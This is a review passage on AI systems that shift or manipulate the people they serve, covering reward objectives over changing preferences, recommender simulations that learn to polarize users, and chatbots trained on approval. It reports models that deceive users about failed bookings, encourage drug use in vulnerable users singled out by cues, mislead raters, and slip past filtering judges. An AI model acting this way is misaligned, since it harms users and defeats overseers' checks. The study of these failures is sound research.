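A technical variant of the reply adds θ to the description of the state and uses a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues answer that this either amounts to real-time reward or leaves open which cognitive state should evaluate each step. They also prove that once designers have chosen an objective, they can rewrite any DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP whose states include the history. An ordinary MDP can therefore express any choice of which self to serve, but the designers still have to make that choice.

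### Serving the person as they were

Initial reward can still give a system a reason to influence people, even though their new preferences never count. Carroll and colleagues call one such flaw reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy under initial reward is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he later returns to his original outlook, the system converts him again, against his wishes at the time. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy content if he were still converted.

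Carroll and colleagues describe a less sinister case based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. A human player, helped by a robot, at first enjoys delivering plates but not onions, and comes to enjoy whichever task they do. If the player put a single onion in a pot, half of their enjoyment would shift to onions, and they would deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximizes reward according to the player's initial preferences would therefore block the player from depositing an onion, even when the onion would help the team's score.

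Under real-time reward, the same robot has the opposite incentive. Each dish requires three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy. The robot therefore gains by blocking the plates until the player switches to onions.

Serving the original self can also push a person away from their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to hate being one.

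The best policy under ambitious Derek's reward function is to make him a poet and keep him one. Becoming a poet changes his cognitive state, and in the new state he scores each further step as a poet at −10. The assistant gains no reward from his loss of ambition, which is a side effect of fulfilling it. Changing −10 to −10,000 would not alter the best policy, because initial reward does not include the unhappy poet's scores. The result can therefore be arbitrarily bad by real-time reward.

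Real-time reward does better here, since its optimal policy leaves Derek alone. The optimal policy under final reward encourages him until the last step and then stops, apparently so that he regains his old ambition in time to approve of his years as a poet. An assistant that makes a new plan at every step would encourage him until this made him unhappy, and then stop.

Parfit held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. If that is right, there is little reason to keep Derek at his desk once his ambition has gone. More troublingly, the system would also have no reason to honour Bob's wish to avoid conspiracy content once it has converted him and he no longer cares about that wish. This wouldn't show that converting him was acceptable.

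Parfit's thesis is also open to dispute. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, the philosopher Luper examines an argument that seems to lead from this thesis to the conclusion that it doesn't matter how events after our deaths affect our desires. Luper finds that the argument equivocates and that Parfit need not accept its conclusion, but also doubts Parfit's case for the original thesis.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including some that count only the preferences a person would have developed without the system. They find that each objective either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* instead uses meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, to limit how far and in what ways a system may change someone. It doesn't assume that the system knows the person's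 true reward. A DR-MDP can represent meta-preferences only indirectly, because its reward functions score events and not the change from one reward function to another.

### How closely real training matches these objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare their objectives with real training methods informally, and the comparisons depend on three idealized assumptions. First, the system's record of the situation must reveal the cognitive state of whoever gives the feedback. Second, people in the same state must change in the same way. Third, training must cover the range of people and situations the system will encounter.

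The match is closest for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. Click histories reveal a good deal about users, and the recommendations might change the same person who clicks. But according to Carroll and colleagues, most deployed recommenders were still myopic in 2024, so the comparison with long-horizon real-time reward didn't directly describe them.

For chatbots, which objective the training resembles depends on what counts as a step. If each step is a token (a word or fragment of a word), standard RLHF resembles final reward, because the rater reads the whole answer before judging it. If each step is a complete answer, the same training resembles a myopic objective, because it leaves out the rest of the conversation. Training a chatbot to maximize the total of users' ratings of every turn in a conversation would resemble real-time reward, but Carroll and colleagues didn't know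 of this as a common practice.

The comparison with final reward also requires a loose sense of preference change, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. The change is in a rater's opinion of an answer while reading it, and the rater often isn't the person in the conversation. This gives the system an incentive to win over raters, which is closer to gaming feedback than to changing what users value. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this incentive may help explain sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Flattery could change a rater's judgment, but raters who already liked agreement would reward the same answers without changing their minds.

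If the assumptions fail, the learned reward function is likely to blend the judgments of many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this blend would give each self the right weight. The blend would also make the incentives harder to predict. Calculating Bob's three totals requires knowing which Bob does the scoring, but a developer who has pooled ratings from thousands of people doesn't know which self is scoring.

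## Simulated recommenders that learn to shift their users

In a simulation, researchers decide how each user responds to a recommendation and how the recommendation changes that user. They can then train a recommender to test whether a learning method that receives only clicks will find and exploit the rule by which users change. Because the researchers write that rule, a simulation can't show that real people change in the same way.

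### Polarizing users before satisfying them

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a test of this kind for user tampering. Their recommender shows one user 30 political posts in a row, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. The discount factor is 0.999, so late clicks count almost as much as early ones. The recommender knows only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked. It trains on five users, who start with these click probabilities:

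| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a "polarization factor". Right-wing users react to left-wing posts the same way, and no click probability can rise above 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarize people, and they call their version greatly simplified.

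The appendix defines the polarization factor as a random variable with an average above 1. How far above 1 must the average be for tampering to pay? Take the strong left user. Showing them a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one costs 0.3 expected clicks, because the click probability is 0.1 instead of 0.4. If the factor averages m, each of the n posts that follow then earns an extra 0.4(m − 1) clicks, provided that they are left-wing and the user is still below the cap. The right-wing post therefore pays for itself if

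$$0.4\,n\,(m-1) > 0.3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n > \frac{0.75}{m-1}$$

At the first step, 29 posts remain, so the factor needs to average only about 1.026 for a right-wing post to make up for its initial loss. If the factor averages 1.1, at least eight posts must follow.

The effects of several such posts in a row compound. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the recommender already knows that the user is strongly left-wing. Showing only left-wing posts earns 12 expected clicks. Showing seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones earns about 18, because the right-wing posts push the user up to the cap. With a factor of 1.05, the best plan starts with twelve right-wing posts but earns only about 14 clicks. With a factor of 1.02, the best plan is never to polarize the user.

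The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained had to infer each user's political leaning during the session. With left-wing users, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then showed mostly left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, so it had not learned to push everyone to the left.

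The polarization rule doesn't apply to centrists, and the recommender mostly showed the centrist user the centrist posts they already preferred. It therefore reserved the phase of unpopular posts for users whose preferences that phase would change. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in the training data, including an "extremely left" one who started with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05.

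Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simple, tabular form of Q-learning, which provably converges on the best policy under suitable conditions. Industrial systems more often use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values, but that method might have settled on a harmless policy merely because it failed to find a better one. The convergence proof requires the recorded state to contain everything relevant to what happens next. That isn't quite true here, because the click counts leave out the order of the posts, but the recommender learned much the same policy each time they retrained it.

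Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the trained recommender with a much simpler one, which chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck to whichever source had the best click rate so far. This baseline earned similar total reward. They conclude that policies without tampering could have done about as well, and that training produced the unsafe one anyway. But the baseline also polarizes users, even though it hasn't learned to. About a third of its random posts to a left-wing user come from the right-wing source, and with a factor of 1.1 these would raise a strong left user's click probability from 0.40 to about 0.56 on average.

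### Selection can reveal a hidden payoff

The Q-learning recommender had a long horizon, so its objective included later clicks. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues had already studied what happens when designers try to leave later rewards out of the objective. Besides the cooperate-or-defect game described earlier, they devised a test for supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict and receives no reward for its effect on the world.

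The program predicts two random numbers that average zero, and training penalizes its squared error. If its predictions had no effect on the numbers, the best prediction would be zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step, so the program can predict it perfectly. Doing this adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error later. It reduces total error over time whenever that variance is greater than 0.25.

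Ordinary training almost never produced this strategy, because each update reduces only the current error, which pulls the prediction back towards zero. Population-based training often did produce it when the population was large. A learner that made the nonzero prediction one step earlier now has an easier task and so scores better, and the selection step copies it.

Selecting more often and from larger populations made learners fail both tests more often. One explanation is that selection is based on results over a longer period than each learner considers. But cooperation also appeared in the game when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was then exploiting the correlation between a learner's present and previous choices, which had also misled Q-learning.

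They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer learning algorithm that maximized total reward over a set number of steps, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one. Q-learning without any selection could exploit only the correlation, and it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Those runs had a contrived start, with one invented memory of defecting and an initial state that recorded cooperation. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The Q-learning result is therefore weaker evidence of a general danger than the population-based training result, although the cooperation persisted when they extended the runs to 50,000 steps.

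### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which places each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step, in a fixed rotation. A learner that gives up reward now to improve its surroundings then leaves the benefit to the next learner, a rival in the selection. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

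In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. It also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation in every run. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after each step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The technique did not work in a more elaborate simulation of a news site. There, a small neural network predicts which of ten types of article a visitor will click on, and its prediction determines the top story. Visitors also come in ten types. Write g for a type's loyalty to the site, W for its interest in each type of article, x for the current visitor's type and ŷ for the type of the top story. After each visit, the simulation makes two changes:

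$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat{y}}, \qquad W_{x,\hat{y}} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat{y}} + 0.003$$

Visitors who like the top story become more likely to return, and all visitors become more interested in its topic. The simulation then rescales the visitor type's interests, so when interest in one topic rises, interest in the others falls.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 matching trials without it. Population-based training, which selected for accuracy, made predictions improve faster and sped up changes in both the audience and its interests. It also increased the total change in interests. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of visitor. Much of the auto-induced distributional shift was therefore a change in who visited, which can happen without anyone changing their mind.

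More accurate recommenders might cause larger shifts however they were trained, so the researchers also compared the two groups at equal accuracy. Recommenders trained with selection produced larger shifts than the others only above 60 per cent accuracy, and smaller ones at low accuracy. They take this to mean that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the opportunity to shift their audience. The comparison is imperfect because an audience of one type is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift. The overall pattern held as long as the visitor types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

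Krueger and colleagues stress that shift occurs in this simulation "by construction", and they find that a change in the training method can increase it. Context swapping made no significant difference to the shift under population-based training, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. Context swapping relies on the copies staying alike, but each copy of the news site developed its own audience, so a recommender that had learned to serve one audience would move to a site where different stories were best.

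### Recommenders built to move people

In both sets of experiments, the system had to learn that changing its users increased its reward. Other researchers have made changing users the goal. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) built on an early version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's work and trained one agent to polarize simulated users and another to depolarize them. Sparr meant this as a warning about a possible future use and did not argue that any platform was doing it.

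Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022) had commercial applications in mind in *Influential Recommender System*. A business picks an item that a user may have no interest in, and the system leads the user to it by recommending a series of intermediate items. In their example, a user named Eric has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the target is the romance *The Notebook*. The system recommends *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, then *Titanic*, which has the same director as *Avatar* but more romance, and finally *The Notebook*.

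The system learns such routes from real viewing histories. During training, it treats the last item in a stretch of someone's history as the target and learns to predict the items that led to it. It also learns an "impressionability" score for each user, which determines how strongly the target affects the choice of the next item. The system can then take a more direct route to the target with people who seem easier to influence.

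Within 20 steps, the routes from Zhu and colleagues' system reached a randomly chosen target 25.9 per cent of the time on a film dataset and 14.2 per cent of the time on a music dataset. The best of the adapted conventional recommenders reached it 7.3 and 6.3 per cent of the time. The figures measure how often the system's own list of recommendations included the target, not how often users were persuaded. Zhu and colleagues assumed that users accept everything they are shown.

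A second measure comes closer to capturing influence. A separate model, trained to predict the next item in a viewing history, ranked the target film about 805 places higher, out of 3,415 films, after the route than before it. But this model was trained on the histories of people who had chosen their own films. It can detect that viewers of *Titanic* often go on to watch *The Notebook*, but those viewers may have liked romances all along. Only an experiment on people like Eric could show whether watching *Titanic* would give him a taste for romance.

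Later work has added user feedback and pursued different aims. In *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024), Bi, Wang and colleagues present steering as a remedy for filter bubbles and polarization, which they attribute partly to systems that passively cater to existing tastes. Their method ranks items by how likely the user is to accept them and how far they would move the user towards the target, and it updates both estimates after each response. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) notes that a user may watch a recommended film without becoming interested in similar ones. Instead of recommending the target to that user, its method shows it to the user's neighbours in the network who already have the matching interest.

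Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, put the preference shift directly into the reward. They want less popular videos to get a fairer share of attention without annoying viewers who prefer hits. One part of their system sets a target, g, in a mathematical space where similar videos lie close together. Another part chooses the recommendations, and earns points for user feedback plus a bonus for moving the user's estimated preference, p, closer to the target:

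$$r^g_t = \text{Distance}(p_t, g_t) - \text{Distance}(p_{t+1}, g_t)$$

In sessions of up to 30 recommendations, the system collected a total feedback reward of 30.0 in a simulator based on one video dataset, compared with 17.4 for the best rival method. In another simulator, it collected 10.0, compared with 6.2. A small weight on the bonus worked best.

Part of the apparent gain in satisfaction from guiding users' tastes comes from the simulator's rules. A simulated user leaves after three consecutive recommendations from the most popular fifth of videos, so any system that offers more obscure ones gets longer sessions. In the first simulator, sessions averaged 28 recommendations, compared with 21 for that rival. The estimated preference only summarizes the user's recent interactions, so it can move because the user has been watching different videos, even if their taste hasn't changed. Xia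 and colleagues leave studies of long-term real-world effects to future work.

### More realistic simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggested that later simulations should include more complex users, longer sessions and effects closer to those measured in real people. Work since then has done some of this, including the 2022 simulations in which Carroll and colleagues tested penalties on preference shifts. Much of the more recent work, however, is about how users change rather than whether a recommender learns to change them.

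*Recommender systems issue polarization in social networks* (Belkin and Madsen, 2025) simulates users who rationally update their beliefs on the evidence they see. Personalized recommendations still increased polarization by a small but significant amount. This result makes it harder to dismiss simulated polarization as a product of assuming gullible users, but it doesn't show that any recommender learned to polarize users.

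Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, simulated a recommender and a social network that change together. They fitted the simulation to data from the social network Mastodon and checked it against another, Bluesky, where its measures of network structure were off by 4 to 6 per cent. Switching recommendations on at step 10 instead of step 40 changed one measure of how tightly users cluster by about 10 per cent among 100 users and by 6 per cent among 5,000. The recommender was trained only to predict who would interact with what, so it had no incentive to influence the network. It did so through a feedback loop, in which its suggestions altered the network and it then retrained on the altered network.

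The loop can also involve the user's own learning. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user two ways of making decisions, one based on habit and the other on planning towards goals. Under a recommender that maximized engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards over their long-term interests. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. Each kind of user was simulated 200 times, for 100,000 steps each time.

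That recommender was a multi-armed bandit, a simple method that keeps a running average of the reward from each option and does not plan ahead. It could foster compulsive use without representing the user's future. A recommender that was also rewarded when users avoided content reduced the addiction-like behaviour, but many users eventually left. Letting feedback to either half of the system train both halves kept more users at a moderate level of use.

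These models are richer than five rows of click probabilities. *Mirroring Users* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to choose from a list of items as a real user with the same history would. But a simulator can do this very well and still be wrong about how the chosen item will change the user's taste, because matching people's next choices doesn't require separating a new taste from one they already had. That effect matters most in a test of user tampering. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, lowering the average polarization factor from 1.05 to 1.02 would be enough to make the best policy for a strong left user a harmless one.

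## Language models trained on approval

In the recommender simulations, researchers wrote a formula for how each user responds and changes. For a chatbot, a second language model can play the user, or real people can rate the answers. The chatbot's reward then comes from the simulated user's or the raters' approval. It can earn that approval by answering well, but also by flattering the person, giving a false answer that sounds right, or changing what the person wants.

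### How approval becomes a reward

Developers collect approval in two main ways. Paid raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Users of a live product react to single answers, for example with a thumbs-up or a heart. Neither group can rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers usually train a reward model, a second network that predicts the raters' or users' approval.

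With comparisons, the reward model gives each answer a score r. Let x be the conversation so far, y_c the answer the rater chose and y_r the one they rejected. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability. If the chosen answer scores two points more than the rejected one, the reward model puts the probability of that choice at 88 per cent. The truth of an answer affects the formula only through the rater's choice.

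When users react to single answers, developers need a reward model that predicts a yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta trained on the hearts people gave its chatbot's answers. Users left a heart on only about 0.1 per cent of messages, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 10 per cent had one. The reward model learned to predict from the recent conversation whether an answer would get a heart. The researchers then trained a chatbot on a mixture of this prediction and separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

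*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and whether the reward model scores it highly. Training directly increases only the reward model's score. People can spot and reject bad answers that exploit a flaw only the reward model has, but if the reward model learned the flaw from people, answers that exploit it will probably convince them too.

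People who rate answers see the text, but often not the sources or software calls behind it. They also usually judge within minutes, while bad advice may take months to do harm. Training on their ratings therefore rewards a false statement as much as a true one if nobody discovers the error before the rating, which makes it a short-term version of the final-reward objective.

### Four kinds of conversation

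In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of what a chatbot learns from such a signal. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only individual answers labelled good or bad, which is the form thumbs-up data takes.

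They ran the method in rounds. In each round, the current model held new conversations, and another language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. One pass of training on both sets produced the model for the next round. The conversations fell into four environments:

| Environment | What the user brings | What earns high ratings | What the model learned |
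|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | Support for the wish | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking-assistance | A request to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | Any reply that doesn't admit the booking failed | To lie about the booking, ignore the error or discourage the user from booking |
| Action-advice | Doubts about whether to try something risky, such as smoking or gambling | A user who tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
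| Political-questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model behaved well except in some action-advice cases. KTO has no special way to search for new strategies and finds them only through random variation in the model's replies. Even so, the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Problematic behaviour also rose sharply when Williams and colleagues repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

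The simulated users' tastes came from the researchers' prompts, so the experiments can't show how often real people reward such replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as the booking software always failing and the harmful choice in action-advice reliably leading to a good experience. The experiments do show that safety training did not stop a model from finding these strategies once they earned more approval.

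The main results come from systems that were close to myopic, because conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. They attribute this to the training method and expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective.

### Changing the user or only the rating

Most of these behaviours are feedback gaming, a term Williams and colleagues introduced for their results. They avoided the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting effect on the user, such as a change in preferences or values.

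One can sort the four environments by whether the rating would change if the user's wishes were fixed. In therapy-talk, the user already wants to drink, so a model that encourages them would earn the same rating. A user who is told that their political views are right would also give the same rating. In booking-assistance, the lie works by giving the user a false belief about what the system has done, and they still want the flight.

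Action-advice is the only one of the four environments designed to reward a preference shift. In one example, a user wonders whether online bingo is a safe way to relax or might lead to a gambling problem. The simulation estimates how likely the user is to play after reading the model's reply, then uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. Users who play enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model gains by making an undecided person want to play. Part of the change may still be in the user's beliefs, because the trained model omits the harmful consequences. The simulation also covers only one decision and doesn't test whether the new preference lasts.

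A smaller example of this is talking a user out of a booking. After the booking software failed, the trained model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If the user loses interest in the trip, the failed booking no longer matters. The researchers counted how often the model tried this, but that count doesn't show how often the simulated users changed their minds.

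### Two users in a hundred

Many people who tell a chatbot therapist about their drinking would rate a reply poorly if it encouraged them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore split the simulated users of therapy-talk into a "gameable" group, who reward harmful encouragement, and a group who don't. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which for gameable users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

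The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users even when they made up only 2 per cent of the population, and it behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It earned high ratings from both groups by telling them apart, whereas treating all users alike would have lowered its ratings from one group or the other.

In one comparison, a man three days off methamphetamine asks a model trained on 10 per cent gameable users whether a small dose would help him get through his shifts. When the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model tells him to take it. When they describe him as willing to examine how his addiction affects his family, it praises his three days without the drug and discusses other ways to cope. The researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as being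 for the user's own good. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The model could also learn from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. When the opening messages didn't differ, the model could still learn something from how the conversation developed, and it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

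### Safety data, judges and standard tests

As one of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training, using examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers from public datasets. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training examples.

The other approach was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a plain instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

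In the booking-assistance task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. The judge was shown the failed software call and told that the user could not see it. It still let many of these conversations through, apparently because discouraging a booking with a remark about the weather doesn't look like deception. Filtering replaced a lie that the user would soon have discovered with an attempt to change what the user wanted, which is harder to detect.

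In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the remaining borderline examples to produce harmful replies. A filter can therefore fail even if nearly every example it passes is acceptable, because training can amplify a tendency that those examples share.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. One sycophancy test asks quiz questions, adds a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a right or wrong answer, and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. Another measures whether feedback on a poem or an argument becomes kinder when the user says they like it. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the model they started from, both on these tests and on a test of toxic language. The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no differently.

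This is probably because a quiz question contains none of the cues that trigger the behaviour. The harmful behaviour spread to some other situations that the tests didn't cover. For example, a model trained on action-advice also lied about bookings. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but left the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk largely intact, so a developer who relied on the scores would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

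### Raters with three minutes

Williams and colleagues did not study real users, and cited a human study by Wen and colleagues as support. In that study, one model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and another wrote short programs. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgments.

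For the passages, the researchers trained one model on a general reward model, built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. They trained another on a reward model specific to the task. For the programs, they gave a point if the code passed the two simplest tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed the raters' judgments a great deal:

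| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters of the task-specific model did worse than a coin toss, which would be wrong about half the time. The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers than the original models did. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a student wrote. The raters spent as much time on the trained models' work as on the original models' work, so they weren't being lazy.

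The study drew wide attention because it seemed to show ordinary training producing this result. In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding plausible. When they reran the original code, the language model gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

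They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages and switched to the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passages therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the change of model or prompting also had an effect.

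According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is true of many rating jobs, but the original paper never mentioned the missing passages, and a developer would normally try to avoid them. Carroll also co-wrote the study of simulated users, so the critique weakens evidence that his earlier paper relied on.

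The critics didn't rerun the human study, so its finding that people approved more wrong answers from these models still stands. The results are good evidence that training against a judge who can't check the facts produces arguments that also mislead people who have three minutes to check them, but poor evidence that this happens when the reward model has the facts. The programming result is less affected because the code truncated only about a third of the problems, though truncation may have contributed there too.

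### How much raters reward agreement

If raters liked agreement for its own sake, models trained on ordinary comparison data would learn to flatter even without missing passages. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this at Meta on three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

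Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a third, which sampled annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference was reasonable, because it was for answers that agreed with people who were right.

The average combines very different results. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points in favour of agreement, while in the five-country dataset it was 2.3 points against. The incentive to flatter therefore depends heavily on whom developers ask for ratings and how they ask. Even when the ratings are sound, a model may learn to agree in general from examples in which the user happened to be right.

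Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that information about the user can push a chatbot towards agreement after training. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Nobody had trained these models to exploit the profiles in the study, but the therapy-talk model used this kind of information to pick its targets.

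### Hearts from real users

Han and colleagues tested their chatbot on live traffic, with at least a million prompts for each version. Giving predicted hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent. A weight three times as large raised it by 28 per cent, from about 1 heart per thousand messages to 1.28. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent with the small weight and 16 per cent with the large one.

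The chatbot also said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

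Here, a system trained on real people's approval learned to pursue the sign of a satisfying conversation, a goodbye, instead of the satisfying conversation itself. Saying goodbye too early resembles the feedback gaming in the simulations, but it is milder because it is a crude trick that deceives nobody. The rise in hearts shows that users liked something about the new replies, but not that their wants or values changed, which Han and colleagues didn't measure.

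### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

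OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The second and fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

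According to the same account, OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. In effect, it used approval to check a model that it had trained partly on approval, so the check was likely to have the same flaw as the training.

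This OpenAI update is the clearest public case of approval training contributing to sycophancy in a major product, but it is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, the update combined several changes, and neither account reports a test with the ratings removed. The accounts also don't establish that users' preferences shifted, which would take experiments on users.

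### What developers changed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback and promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions.

Meta describes a more cautious use of reactions in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which reports on 15 versions of a model behind the company's social chat characters. The researchers experimented with predicting thumbs-ups, hearts and other reactions, but ended up predicting only whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation. They used these two predictions only to select examples for fine-tuning. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators, but they ranked replies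 by how engaging they were, so the goal was still to hold users' attention.

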